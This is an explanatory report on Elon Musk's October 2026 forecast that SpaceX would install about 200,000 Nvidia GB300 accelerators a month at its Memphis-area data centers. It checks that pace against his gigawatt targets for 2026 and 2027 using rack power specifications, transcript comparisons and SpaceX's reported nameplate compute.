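# Musk's October 2026 pledge to install 200,000 Nvidia GB300 accelerators a month at SpaceX

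## SpaceX's data centers and the chips in them

SpaceX is an American company, led by Elon Musk, that launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Since February 2026 it has also owned AI data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. On SpaceX's third-quarter earnings call on October 20, 2026, Musk said the company expected to bring about 200,000 Nvidia GB300 accelerators online every month for the rest of the year and to keep that pace in 2027. An accelerator is a processor built for AI work, and GB300 is the Nvidia generation that SpaceX is installing in 2026. "Online" means installed, powered and able to run work.

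### How a rocket company came to own data centers

The data centers came with xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 to develop the Grok language models. xAI opened its first large site, Colossus, in 2024 and took over the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX then acquired xAI in a merger that took effect on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock market listing. SpaceX paid in shares, at prices that valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at about $250 billion, according to Granda's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026), an analysis for the research firm PitchBook.

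SpaceX explains the merger by its plan to put AI computers on satellites, where nearly constant sunlight should make electricity cheap. Granda pointed to a more immediate reason, which was that xAI was spending an estimated $1 billion a month and SpaceX had the earnings to support it. The accounts in the prospectus fit that explanation, since in 2025 the AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations while the division that includes Starlink earned $4.4 billion. The October pledge concerns data centers on the ground.

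SpaceX shares began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12, 2026. The offering raised about $85.7 billion after costs, according to SpaceX's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The listing makes the pledge easier to track, because a public company must publish results every quarter and SpaceX includes a figure for its computing capacity. Outsiders previously had to rely mostly on Musk's own statements and satellite photographs.

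xAI built the data centers to train and run Grok, but SpaceX now rents much of the capacity to other AI companies. In May 2026 it agreed to give Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, access to roughly 325,000 accelerators, and within weeks it made a similar deal with Google for about 110,000, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, reported. By the third quarter, SpaceX's AI revenue had passed Starlink's. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, listed the computing leases among the causes, along with Grok and the purchase of Cursor, a coding tool. Late accelerators would thus cost SpaceX rent as well as slow down its own models.

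### Accelerators and racks

Many sources call an accelerator a GPU (graphics processing unit) because the design descends from chips that drew images for video games. Training or running a language model consists largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators every year or two, and the next is Vera Rubin. SpaceX's sites contain H100 and H200 accelerators, whose designs are several years old, alongside the newer GB200 and GB300. Musk said on SpaceX's *Second Quarter 2026 Webcast* (2026) that the company had decided to build only on Nvidia hardware from then on, so it has no backup supplier.

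SpaceX installs GB300 accelerators in racks, as Nvidia designed them to be used. A rack is a cabinet roughly as tall as a large refrigerator and holds 72 accelerators. It has 18 computing trays, each with four accelerators and two ordinary processors. Other trays hold switches that link all 72 accelerators so closely that software can treat the rack almost as one very large accelerator. The chips produce too much heat in too little space for fans alone to remove, so pipes carry liquid coolant to them.

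With 72 accelerators to a rack, 200,000 a month would fill nearly 2,800 racks, or more than 90 a day. Each rack needs a power feed and a cooling loop before it can run, so a company can own many accelerators, and even have them bolted to the floor, without having them online.

The "GB" in GB200 and GB300 stands for Grace and Blackwell, Nvidia's names for the ordinary processor and the accelerator. Each module has one Grace and two Blackwells, so the number of modules is half the number of accelerators.

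### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

Colossus 1, which SpaceX calls Colossus, is on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis and holds mostly older accelerators. Wccftech, a hardware news site, put the total in May 2026 at more than 220,000, made up of H100s, H200s and about 30,000 GB200s. xAI converted an existing factory and had the first cluster running in 122 days. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. The comparison favors SpaceX because it sets the first part of a conversion against a whole site built on empty land.

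Colossus 2 is the newer complex, still under construction, and holds GB200s and GB300s. Its several data centers are split between Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. SpaceX says the first cluster here took 91 days. It must have started counting well after the project began, because xAI acquired the land in March 2025 and the data center came online in January 2026, according to the news article *Musk: SpaceX Is Actively Seeking More AI Compute Customers* (2026).

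Sources disagree on how many accelerators the two complexes hold together. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* cites the listing documents for roughly 100,000 H100s, 110,000 GB200s and 110,000 GB300s, with at least 220,000 more GB300s planned. Without the planned ones, the total is about 320,000. Wccftech gives a figure of over 550,000 for Colossus 2 alone, which with Colossus 1 makes more than 770,000.

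The lower total of 320,000 accelerators looks too low. SpaceX has promised a combined 435,000 to Anthropic and Google, and in the spring it reported about 1.0 gigawatt of computing capacity. That would be more than 3 kilowatts for each of the 320,000 accelerators, well above what even a GB300 needs with its share of the rack. Perhaps the listing documents count GB200 and GB300 modules, which contain two accelerators each. That would raise the installed total to about 540,000 and explain most of the discrepancy, but it is only an inference from the arithmetic. Published chip counts are therefore of little use for checking the pledge.

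### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

Data center companies mostly describe the size of their data centers in units of electrical power. Watts measure how fast a device uses electricity. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. A toaster draws about 1,000 watts, so one gigawatt would run a million toasters at once.

Measuring data centers by power has two advantages over counting chips. It puts different generations on one scale, whereas a chip count treats an H100 and a GB300 as equal even though they differ greatly in power use and output. Power is also usually what is in short supply. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that how fast it can add computing depends on the available power and on the "powered shell," a building with electricity ready for the racks. Accelerators beyond what the shell can power are of no use until it is extended.

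Gigawatts measure the power the machines draw, and newer accelerators do more computing per watt. A gigawatt of GB300s can therefore do considerably more computing than a gigawatt of H100s, so growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing whenever the hardware is improving.

### Nameplate compute, IT power and facility power

Even "gigawatts" can refer to several different quantities at the same site, and much of the confusion about SpaceX's capacity comes from mixing them.

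SpaceX reports what it calls nameplate compute, which its listing documents define as the number of GPUs installed in its data centers at the end of the period multiplied by their "all-in power draw." *Musk: SpaceX Is Actively Seeking More AI Compute Customers* reproduces the definition. The all-in draw is the power one accelerator needs plus its share of the power for the processors, networking and other equipment in the rack. The figure appears to exclude cooling, since SpaceX describes its 1.0 GW of compute as having "additional power capacity available for data center operations."

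IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Outside estimators such as the research group Epoch AI report this measure. Facility power also includes cooling, power conversion losses, and everything else on the site, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness is facility power divided by IT power.

Suppose a building contains 50,000 accelerators with an all-in draw of 2 kilowatts each. Its nameplate compute is 100 megawatts. When every accelerator runs at full load, IT power is also 100 megawatts. If cooling and other overhead use another 20 megawatts, facility power is 120 megawatts and the power usage effectiveness is 1.2. If 10,000 of the accelerators don't have a power connection yet, IT power falls to 80 megawatts and facility power to about 96, but nameplate compute stays at 100 because all 50,000 accelerators are installed.

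So the figure that SpaceX publishes each quarter can be higher than what is online, and the pledge is about what is online. Colossus 2 suggests how large the gap can be. When it opened in January 2026, Musk put it at 1 GW, while satellite images from that month reportedly showed enough cooling equipment for 350 MW. At the end of March, SpaceX's nameplate figure for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined was 1.0 GW.

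### The reported figures

SpaceX's nameplate compute has grown as follows.

| End of | Nameplate compute | Increase since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.4 GW | | SpaceX |
| March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.6 GW in nine months | SpaceX |
| June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 0.4 GW in three months | SpaceX |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 0.3 GW in three months | EconoTimes |

The September figure comes from SpaceX's third-quarter results by way of EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

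SpaceX's corrected figure for June 2025 is 0.4 GW. In a footnote to that figure in its second-quarter release, SpaceX explained that this version corrects a typographical error in the one it sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, gave the same figure, as 400 megawatts, on the results call that day. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated it, as did Bavto (2026), writing for the data center site Baxtel. A different figure for June 2025 may come from the uncorrected version.

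The increases in the table are incremental capacity, the amount SpaceX added during each period. SpaceX rounds to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the true addition in the third quarter could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.4 GW. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures alone whether the buildout slowed over the summer or held steady.

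## What Musk said on October 20, 2026

SpaceX released its third-quarter results after the US stock market closed on October 20, 2026, and then held a call with analysts. Musk spoke first, discussing the Starship rocket and Starlink before turning to the data centers. Within a few sentences, he gave the figure of 200,000 accelerators a month and several forecasts for the end of 2026 and for 2027. He was much surer of some than of others, which short summaries tend to leave out.

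The primary record is the recording SpaceX broadcast on X. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares three published transcripts and quotes the main forecasts in English. *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (金融界, 2026), on a financial news site, has a longer text, a Chinese translation of Musk's opening remarks. The translation is useful for the order and context of what he said but less useful for judging how certain he was, because where the English quotation is "highly confident," the Chinese phrase is closer to "fairly confident."

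### The forecasts one by one

Musk began by saying that power, cooling and other infrastructure now limit AI computing more than chips do. He said SpaceX could build this infrastructure faster than anyone else because it had assigned its rocket team to the work.

Musk said that, based on current progress, he expected SpaceX to bring "roughly 200,000 GB300s online per month" for the rest of 2026 and to keep up that pace in 2027. He added that the 2027 installations would mainly use Vera Rubin, the next generation. He did not present any of this as a commitment.

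He did not say clearly whether October counted. The statement covers about 600,000 accelerators by New Year if it did and about 400,000 if it did not. Musk had written on X on September 24 that he expected 220,000 GB300s to come into use at Colossus 2 the following week, another 220,000 in November and, with luck, 220,000 more in late December, according to *马斯克豪言：SpaceX数据中心GPU数量到年底翻一倍*, a news brief from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. That is three batches in about three months, close to the rate he gave in October. The October statement therefore mostly repeated his earlier schedule for 2026, without the remark about luck, and added an extension into 2027.

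The September post also suggests that SpaceX switches accelerators on in large blocks, so a month with nothing new online, or a week with 220,000, would not by itself show whether SpaceX was behind or ahead of the pledged pace.

Musk forecast that SpaceX would have "roughly 3 gigawatts" of compute at the end of 2026, then said the figure might be between 2.5 and 3 GW.

Musk used his strongest language about 2027, saying he was "highly confident of 10 gigawatts incremental," meaning 10 GW added during the year. He also said he would be "surprised if we brought on less than 13 gigawatts" by the end of 2027. Despite the words "brought on," the 13 GW must be total capacity, because he had just described the 10 GW as an addition to about 3 GW.

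The two statements don't quite match at the low end. If SpaceX starts 2027 with 2.5 GW and adds 10 GW, it ends the year with 12.5 GW. That would meet the forecast Musk was highly confident of, but the total would still surprise him.

Musk also said that SpaceX planned to add 20 GW of power and cooling in 2027, so that neither would delay the accelerators. He called this difficult but not impossible. Separately, he said there was a small but "non-zero possibility" that more than 20 GW of compute would be online in 2027, where previously the chance had been zero.

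According to the Chinese text, SpaceX also intends to finish a cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin accelerators for training Grok by the end of the second quarter, presumably of 2027. This plan has had less attention, and Musk did not say how confident he was in it. It is still useful to anyone following the pledge because it sets a date for a large number of Rubins well before the end of 2027.

Musk did not specify whether his gigawatts were nameplate compute, which includes installed accelerators that have no power yet. On the August call he had spoken of "cumulative compute online." Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, repeated the forecast as nameplate compute, and Musk did not correct him. A reported 13 GW of nameplate compute at the end of 2027 would therefore meet the forecast as Jonas restated it, but might fall short of it as Musk had earlier worded it.

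### Summaries that go further than Musk did

Musk said that 2027 would be mainly Vera Rubin, so "200,000 GB300s a month through 2027" misstates the hardware for most of the period. Reading "the same pace" as a fixed number of chips is also hard to reconcile with his other forecasts. Installing 200,000 GB300s a month for twelve months would add less than 5 GW even if each accelerator needed 2 kilowatts, under half of the 10 GW he was highly confident of. He may have meant the pace of construction more loosely, or expected the monthly number to rise.

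On the August call, Musk committed SpaceX to Nvidia and gave Vera Rubin as the reason. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reported that SpaceX was building exclusively on Vera Rubin, but the company was still installing GB300s months later.

The forecast is also commonly shortened to "at least 13 GW." Cape Fear Advisors' article opens by describing a target of 13 GW or more, although it quotes the forecast accurately further down. Musk said he would be surprised by less than 13 GW, which means he thought a lower figure was unlikely. He did not say how unlikely, and he set no minimum.

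A third slip is to confuse capacity added with total capacity. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) wrote in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that SpaceX had raised its estimate to about 13 GW "in 2027," and their subtitle refers to making 13 GW in a year and a half. SpaceX already had 1.4 GW in the middle of 2026, so reaching a total of 13 GW by the end of 2027 would mean building about 11.6 GW over that period, of which Musk assigned 10 GW to 2027.

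Some accounts understate what Musk said. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) reports that SpaceX "could" add 10 GW, which is weaker than "highly confident." A fair summary is that Musk expects about 200,000 accelerators a month, GB300s in 2026 and mostly Vera Rubins after that, and would be surprised by a total below 13 GW at the end of 2027.

### Where the transcripts differ

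Transcripts of earnings calls contain mistakes, often because some numbers sound alike. SpaceX opens its own transcript of the August call with a warning that it may contain material errors and advises readers to check the webcast.

All three of the October transcripts that Cape Fear Advisors read have "roughly 200,000" in Musk's prepared remarks. The monthly figure came up again in an answer to JPMorgan's analyst, where two transcripts have 220,000 and one has 20,000. The 20,000 figure is almost certainly an error, because SpaceX could not get from 1.7 GW to 2.5 GW by the end of the year at that rate. Cape Fear Advisors assumed that each accelerator needs between 1.4 and 2.0 kilowatts, including its share of the rack, so 20,000 of them would add at most 0.04 GW a month.

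The figures of 200,000 and 220,000 may not conflict. Musk's September schedule was in batches of 220,000, so that is probably the actual batch size and 200,000 a rounded version. The 10 percent difference adds up to 240,000 accelerators over a year. It is safer to hold SpaceX to 200,000, because all the transcripts agree on that figure and Musk gave it in prepared remarks.

The transcripts also disagree on chief financial officer Bret Johnsen's forecast of SpaceX's nameplate compute at the end of October. In two transcripts he expects nearly 2.2 GW, and in another nearly 2 GW. Cape Fear Advisors thought the lower figure fitted better. A month at the pledged rate adds about 0.3 to 0.4 GW, which would take SpaceX from September's 1.7 GW to between 2.0 and 2.1 GW. But if the September total was rounded down from just under 1.75 GW and the accelerators draw as much power as the estimate allows,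 the result is almost 2.2 GW.

This matters more than the dispute over the monthly count, because Johnsen was talking about a date only 11 days away. An increase to nearly 2 GW would mean SpaceX added about as much in October as in the whole third quarter. An increase to 2.2 GW would be well above that, and also above the pledged pace. The recording can show which number he gave but not whether SpaceX reached it, and the company's quarterly results include no separate figure for the end of October.

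### What rose between August and October

Musk and Johnsen gave earlier forecasts on August 4, 2026, during SpaceX's first results call as a public company. The August entries below come from the transcript SpaceX published.

| | August 4 | October 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pace | None given | About 200,000 GB300s for the rest of 2026; same pace in 2027, mainly with Vera Rubin |
| Compute at end of 2026 | Over 2 GW | Roughly 3 GW, perhaps 2.5 |
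| Compute added in 2027 | None given | 10 GW, "highly confident" |
| Compute at end of 2027 | "Closer to 10 gigawatts" than 5 | "Surprised" by less than 13 GW |
| Power and cooling | 20 GW online by end of 2027, "tentative"; about 15 GW expected | 20 GW added during 2027 |
| More than 20 GW of compute | Not mentioned | A small possibility |

The forecast for the end of 2027 rose the most. In August, Musk had said it would be closer to 10 GW than to 5, which literally means anything above 7.5 GW, and he hedged with "may" and "let's say." On October 20, eleven weeks later, he said he would be surprised by less than 13 GW. The increase is at least 3 GW if he had 10 in mind in August, and up to 5.5 GW if he had the lowest number that fits his words. Either increase is more than all the compute SpaceX had at the time.

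Musk's target for power and cooling stayed at 20 GW, but its meaning seems to have changed. In August he wanted a total of 20 GW online by the end of 2027. In October he spoke of adding 20 GW during the year, on top of what SpaceX would already have. In August he had also said that he did not think SpaceX would reach 20 GW. He wanted projects that added up to that much, but assumed that about a quarter of them would run late, leaving close to 15 GW. His opening remarks in October made no such allowance for delays, though he conceded that the plan would be difficult.

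The August discussion of power began when Jonas asked Musk how confident he was about permits, chips and turbines. Musk said SpaceX expected a large share of Nvidia's output, and he gave the 20 GW target for power. He did not address permits.

Between the two calls, Musk was more pessimistic about the industry as a whole. In an August 29 post reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026), he said the consensus estimate was that about 15 GW of the AI compute produced in 2027 would be impossible to turn on that year. He blamed both the search for power and the work of installing transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, chillers and networks. His October forecast therefore assumes that SpaceX will largely avoid a problem he expects its competitors to face.

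The capacity SpaceX had reported by October 20 was growing far more slowly than Musk was now forecasting. It rose by 0.3 GW in the third quarter, which gives little reason for such a large increase in the forecast. Musk may have had good private grounds for raising it, such as sites under construction or firmer promises from Nvidia.

### What the forecasts commit SpaceX to

Musk's October statement, which this report calls a pledge, was a forecast to investors and has no legal force. He did not sign a contract to install the accelerators, and no customer or shareholder can sue to make SpaceX install them. The forecast does not change the terms of SpaceX's contracts to provide computing to Anthropic and Google.

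US securities law treats a prediction like this as a forward-looking statement. Congress created a "safe harbor" for such statements in 1995 because executives were avoiding forecasts for fear of being sued by investors if they turned out wrong. A company is generally protected from private lawsuits if it identifies the statement as a forecast and warns of the important factors that could make it wrong. Even without an adequate warning, investors must still prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

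Andrea Williams, SpaceX's head of investor relations, opened the August call with the usual cautions that the forecasts reflected expectations "as of today," that results could differ materially, and that SpaceX's regulatory filings described the risks. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the October webcast also began with the standard caution, and the accompanying release listed the "ability to expand nameplate compute" among its forward-looking statements. The safe harbor does not require a company to update its forecasts, so SpaceX could fall behind in November without having to announce it under that law.

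The protection covers predictions but not statements of existing fact. If SpaceX had knowingly misreported its end-of-September capacity of 1.7 GW, cautionary language about the future would not protect it. The quarterly capacity figures therefore deserve more trust than the forecasts, even though they are not part of the audited accounts and SpaceX chose how to define capacity.

The October forecast may still be sincere. Companies put the same legal label on careful and careless forecasts, so the label doesn't show how much thought went into a number. On the same call, Musk predicted annualized revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, then handed over to his colleagues "on that crazy note." If SpaceX missed its forecast, it would lose credibility with investors and probably some rent from customers waiting for capacity.

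### Musk in Memphis, and extra pay for staff

Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla, said on the call that he had recently spent a lot of time in Memphis, often four days a week, working day and night to get Colossus 2 running.

In early October, SpaceX also emailed all staff, offering an extra 20 percent of their base salary or hourly wage if they volunteered to work temporarily at the data centers in Memphis or Southaven. Business Insider obtained the email, and EconoTimes' *Business Insider Reports SpaceX 20% Premium for Data Center Assignments* (2026) puts the assignments at six weeks. 金融界's *SpaceX为孟菲斯数据中心建设招募志愿者，参与员工可获20%额外津贴* (2026) gives six weeks as the minimum and adds that volunteers could earn a bonus tied to the project's success.

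The email called for people to lead teams and clear obstacles so that SpaceX could bring more supercomputers online. Volunteers did not have to be managers already, and construction experience was welcome, but motivation mattered most. SpaceX preferred employees with at least a year at the company and required that they be performing well, so it was willing to take good employees away from rockets and satellites for weeks at a time. It had done something similar in 2022, when it offered raises of 10 to 25 percent to staff who moved temporarily to be near the Starship launch site.

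Musk also replaced several of the data center team's leaders with executives from the rocket and satellite internet businesses after some civil engineering concerns, according to The Information's article *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*.

All this is good evidence that the buildout is a priority, because Musk's time and experienced SpaceX engineers are both in limited supply, and the company is committing both to Memphis. The email also went out before the October 20 call, so SpaceX did not come up with the offer to support the new forecasts.

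The email is much weaker evidence about how many accelerators will come online. A company might send extra people because the work is going well and it wants to go faster, or because the work is behind and the site is short of supervisors. The change of leadership after engineering concerns fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The published accounts of the email do not include the number of employees who accepted, and even a large number would measure effort rather than output.

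## Converting accelerators per month into gigawatts

Musk gave both a monthly number of accelerators and totals in gigawatts, so it is possible to check whether the two agree. For nameplate compute, the conversion is a single multiplication that uses each accelerator's all-in power draw:

accelerators × kilowatts per accelerator ÷ 1,000,000 = gigawatts

At 2 kilowatts each, 200,000 new accelerators add 0.4 GW a month. SpaceX's definition doesn't give the power per accelerator, which differs between generations, so outsiders have to estimate it from hardware specifications.

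### How much power a GB300 needs

Each accelerator in a GB300 rack is rated at 1.4 kW, according to SemiAnalysis' specification page *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. The easiest way to include the rack's other equipment is to divide the whole rack's power by its 72 accelerators.

ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72* gives the typical operating power of Supermicro's rack as 132 to 140 kW, or 1.83 to 1.94 kW per accelerator. Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment, planned for up to 142 kW per rack, or 1.97 kW per accelerator, according to ITWeb's *Vertiv develops energy-efficient cooling, power reference architecture for NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 platform* (2025). SemiAnalysis's all-in figure is higher, at 2.12 kW per accelerator, but it includes a share of the cooling, which SpaceX leaves out.

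By SpaceX's definition, a GB300 needs about 1.8 to 2.0 kW, so 1.9 kW is a reasonable single estimate. Cape Fear Advisors gives a range of 1.4 to 2.0 kW. The top of that range matches the rack specifications, but the bottom is the accelerator's rating alone and excludes the rest of the rack.

SpaceX's own figures support this conversion. In a September 24 post, Musk said Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, with another 220,000 GB300s due to start running the following week, according to 财联社's *马斯克放下豪言* (2026). Six days later, SpaceX's nameplate compute was 1.7 GW. Epoch AI puts the IT power of Colossus 1 at 340 MW, which leaves about 1.36 GW for Colossus 2.

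Dividing that by the 550,000 accelerators already there gives 2.5 kW each, more than any of the rack specifications. Including the next 220,000 lowers the figure to 1.8 kW. The lower figure is more believable because accelerators due to start within days were probably already in their racks, and nameplate compute includes installed accelerators whether or not they are running.

### The last three months of 2026

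If October counts toward the pledge, SpaceX would add 600,000 accelerators by the end of the year. At Cape Fear Advisors' figure of 1.4 to 2.0 kW per accelerator, they would draw 0.84 to 1.2 GW. Adding September's 1.7 GW gives a total of 2.5 to 2.9 GW, which fits Musk's forecast of roughly 3 GW, or perhaps 2.5. The table shows the year-end total under different assumptions.

| Accelerators added after September | At 1.4 kW | At 1.9 kW | At 2.0 kW |
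|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (November and December only) | 2.3 GW | 2.5 GW | 2.5 GW |
| 600,000 (October to December) | 2.5 GW | 2.8 GW | 2.9 GW |
| 660,000 (three batches of 220,000) | 2.6 GW | 3.0 GW | 3.0 GW |

The monthly pace and the year-end forecast are therefore consistent. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) puts the total after all three batches at nearly 1.44 million accelerators. Dividing 2.5 to 3 GW by that total gives 1.7 to 2.1 kW per accelerator, which is also about right for a fleet made up mostly of GB300s.

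SpaceX could end the year at 2.5 GW and still have fully met Musk's September schedule. This would happen if the September total already included the first batch of 220,000, because the other two would add only about 0.8 GW.

Musk also said the batches are multiples of 110,000 because the number of fiber-optic cables that can run to a central switch limits how many accelerators SpaceX can connect in one cluster. Each block of 110,000 GB300s adds about 0.2 GW, so SpaceX's capacity is likely to rise in steps of 0.2 or 0.4 GW.

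### Whether a GB300 is one accelerator or two

GB300 can also refer to a module, and sources differ on how many accelerators it contains. Sun's comparison of Nvidia's systems counts two in the older GB200 module, while OpenZeka's product page *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* counts four in the GB300 module. If Musk meant modules of two, 200,000 a month would be 400,000 accelerators.

That reading doesn't fit his forecast for the end of 2026. Installing 200,000 two-accelerator modules a month for three months would bring 1.2 million accelerators online and add 1.7 to 2.4 GW. SpaceX would finish the year with 3.4 to 4.1 GW, well above the 3 GW Musk expected. With four accelerators per module, the total would exceed his forecast by even more.

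The September count is a better test because it describes hardware that was already in place. If those 550,000 GB200s and GB300s had been two-accelerator modules, Colossus 2 would have held 1.1 million accelerators. Sun lists up to 1.2 kW for the accelerator in a GB200, and the one in a GB300 is rated at 1.4 kW. The accelerators alone would have come to 1.5 GW, and Colossus 1 would have brought the total to about 1.8 GW before counting the other equipment in Colossus 2's racks. SpaceX reported 1.7 GW, so Musk must have been counting single accelerators.

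SpaceX's listing documents probably did the same, since they also give 110,000 GB200s. The installed total in the documents is low for the 1.0 GW reported at the end of March, but SpaceX may by then have installed some of the 220,000 GB300s that the documents list as planned. If it had installed a little over half of them, the power per accelerator at Colossus 2 would be about 1.9 kW.

### Why GB300s cannot deliver the 2027 target

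Installing 200,000 accelerators a month for a year would total 2.4 million. If all were GB300s, they would add 3.4 to 4.8 GW based on Cape Fear Advisors' range for power per accelerator, or 4.6 GW at 1.9 kW each.

Musk's 10 GW would require 2.4 million accelerators that each need about 4.2 kW, more than twice what a GB300 needs. To reach 10 GW with GB300s alone, SpaceX would have to install about 440,000 a month. The Vera Rubins planned for most of 2027 need more power than GB300s.

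### How much power a Vera Rubin needs

A Vera Rubin rack also holds 72 accelerators. Sun's table calls it the NVL144 because each accelerator contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, but Nvidia now sells it as the NVL72. An estimate based on the older name could count each accelerator twice.

Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kW at the highest power setting, MaxP, in its data center planning guide. That is 3.15 kW per accelerator, about 60 percent more than a GB300. The accelerator itself accounts for much of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reported that Nvidia had raised the accelerator's rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kW.

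Operators can also run the accelerators at a lower-power setting, MaxQ, which gives the most work per watt. Hashrate Index lists about 190 kW per rack for MaxQ and 230 kW for MaxP. Nvidia's guide has no MaxQ figure for the rack, but the 40 kW difference is plausible because it equals about 0.55 kW per accelerator, close to the reported increase in the accelerator's rating. At MaxQ, a Vera Rubin would need about 2.6 kW.

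The highest figure, 4.34 kW per accelerator, comes from *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* by Supermicro, a server maker. The design fits 1,152 accelerators in 16 racks within a 5-megawatt power envelope. The racks account for only 3.6 megawatts. The other 1.4 megawatts has to cover cooling and other equipment outside the racks, plus any margin, and much of it shouldn't be counted as nameplate compute.

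Nameplate power per Vera Rubin is therefore probably between 3.15 kW and about 3.6 kW. The upper figure includes a rough allowance for equipment outside the rack. SemiAnalysis' all-in figure for the GB300 is 8 to 16 percent above the rack specifications, and adding the same percentages to 3.15 kW gives 3.4 to 3.65 kW. SpaceX may use a lower figure if it plans to run the accelerators at MaxQ.

| Power per Vera Rubin | Basis | Added by 200,000 a month for a year | Monthly number needed for 10 GW |
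|---|---|---|---|
| 2.64 kW | Rack at MaxQ, unconfirmed | 6.3 GW | 316,000 |
| 3.15 kW | Rack at MaxP | 7.6 GW | 264,000 |
| 3.6 kW | Rack plus an allowance for other equipment | 8.6 GW | 231,000 |
| 4.34 kW | Whole installation, including cooling | 10.4 GW | 192,000 |

### How far apart the pace and the target are

Installing 200,000 Vera Rubins a month, and no other accelerators, would add about 7.6 to 8.6 GW in 2027. SpaceX would end the year with 10 to 11.6 GW, depending on its capacity at the start, and fall short of Musk's 13 GW. Adding 10 GW would take 230,000 to 265,000 Vera Rubins a month, which is 15 to 30 percent more.

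The gap is small enough that rounding could explain part of it. If the real number is 220,000 a month, as in Musk's September schedule, a year of Vera Rubins adds 8.3 to 9.5 GW, and the top of that range is close to the target.

Any GB300s that SpaceX installs in 2027 widen the gap again. Installing only GB300s for the first three months would add 600,000 of them, or about 1.1 GW. SpaceX would then have to install 275,000 to 310,000 Vera Rubins a month for the remaining nine months to add the other 8.9 GW. The cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubins that Musk wants finished by the end of the second quarter would provide about 1.4 to 1.6 GW of the 10 GW planned for 2027, which is nearly as much as all the compute SpaceX had in September 2026.

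Another possibility is that Musk's gigawatts for 2027 include cooling. At Supermicro's 4.34 kW per accelerator, 200,000 a month comes to 10.4 GW over the year, almost exactly his forecast. The 2026 numbers don't rule this out, because 1.44 million accelerators at SemiAnalysis' 2.12 kW, which includes cooling, come to 3.05 GW. The match may be a coincidence, as 5 megawatts is a round number that Supermicro chose for planning. If Musk did include cooling, SpaceX could install 200,000 accelerators a month all year and still report much less than 13 GW of nameplate compute.

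Keeping the promised monthly pace would therefore not be enough to meet the gigawatt target for 2027, unless SpaceX counts more than the power used by the racks.

### Other published estimates

In August, when Musk was talking about something closer to 10 GW than 5 by the end of 2027, The Decoder estimated that the expansion could take more than two million Vera Rubins. Going from 1.4 to 10 GW means adding 8.6 GW, or 4.3 kW for each of two million accelerators. At 3.15 to 3.6 kW each, SpaceX would need 2.4 to 2.7 million, so the estimate was correct but on the low side. It is now out of date because the target is higher. Adding 10 GW in 2027 alone would take 2.8 to 3.2 million.

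SemiAnalysis wrote after the August call that Musk was "conservatively" aiming to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, possibly well over 10. Installing 200,000 Vera Rubins a month for a year would add 6.3 GW at MaxQ or 7.6 GW at MaxP, both within the 6 to 8 GW range. Musk's October monthly figure therefore fits SemiAnalysis' account of his August plans better than it fits his own October target.

Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that their firm had heard in June of a SpaceX order for 5 to 10 GW of additional capacity in 2027. That is 1.4 to 3.2 million Vera Rubins. The pledged pace of 200,000 a month, or 2.4 million a year, falls inside that range, but so would 120,000 a month, so the report is little help in checking the pledge.

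Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla investor with a large following, estimated in late September that the two Colossus sites provided more than 2 GW, according to 财联社. SpaceX gave a figure of 1.7 GW a few days later. Merritt's estimate would be about right for power including cooling but too high for nameplate compute.

### What a gigawatt provides in computing

The conversion to gigawatts doesn't show how much computing the accelerators do with the electricity. Nvidia promotes performance per watt as the best measure of AI hardware, for example in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. Nvidia benefits from this measure because its newest products score well on it, but the argument is sound for a buyer like SpaceX that has a limited supply of electricity.

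Manufacturers express computing speed in arithmetic operations per second. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, an exaflop is a thousand petaflops, and a zettaflop is a thousand exaflops. Speed depends on the precision of the numbers. Accelerators are fastest with 4-bit numbers, which take up little memory but can represent only a few different values.

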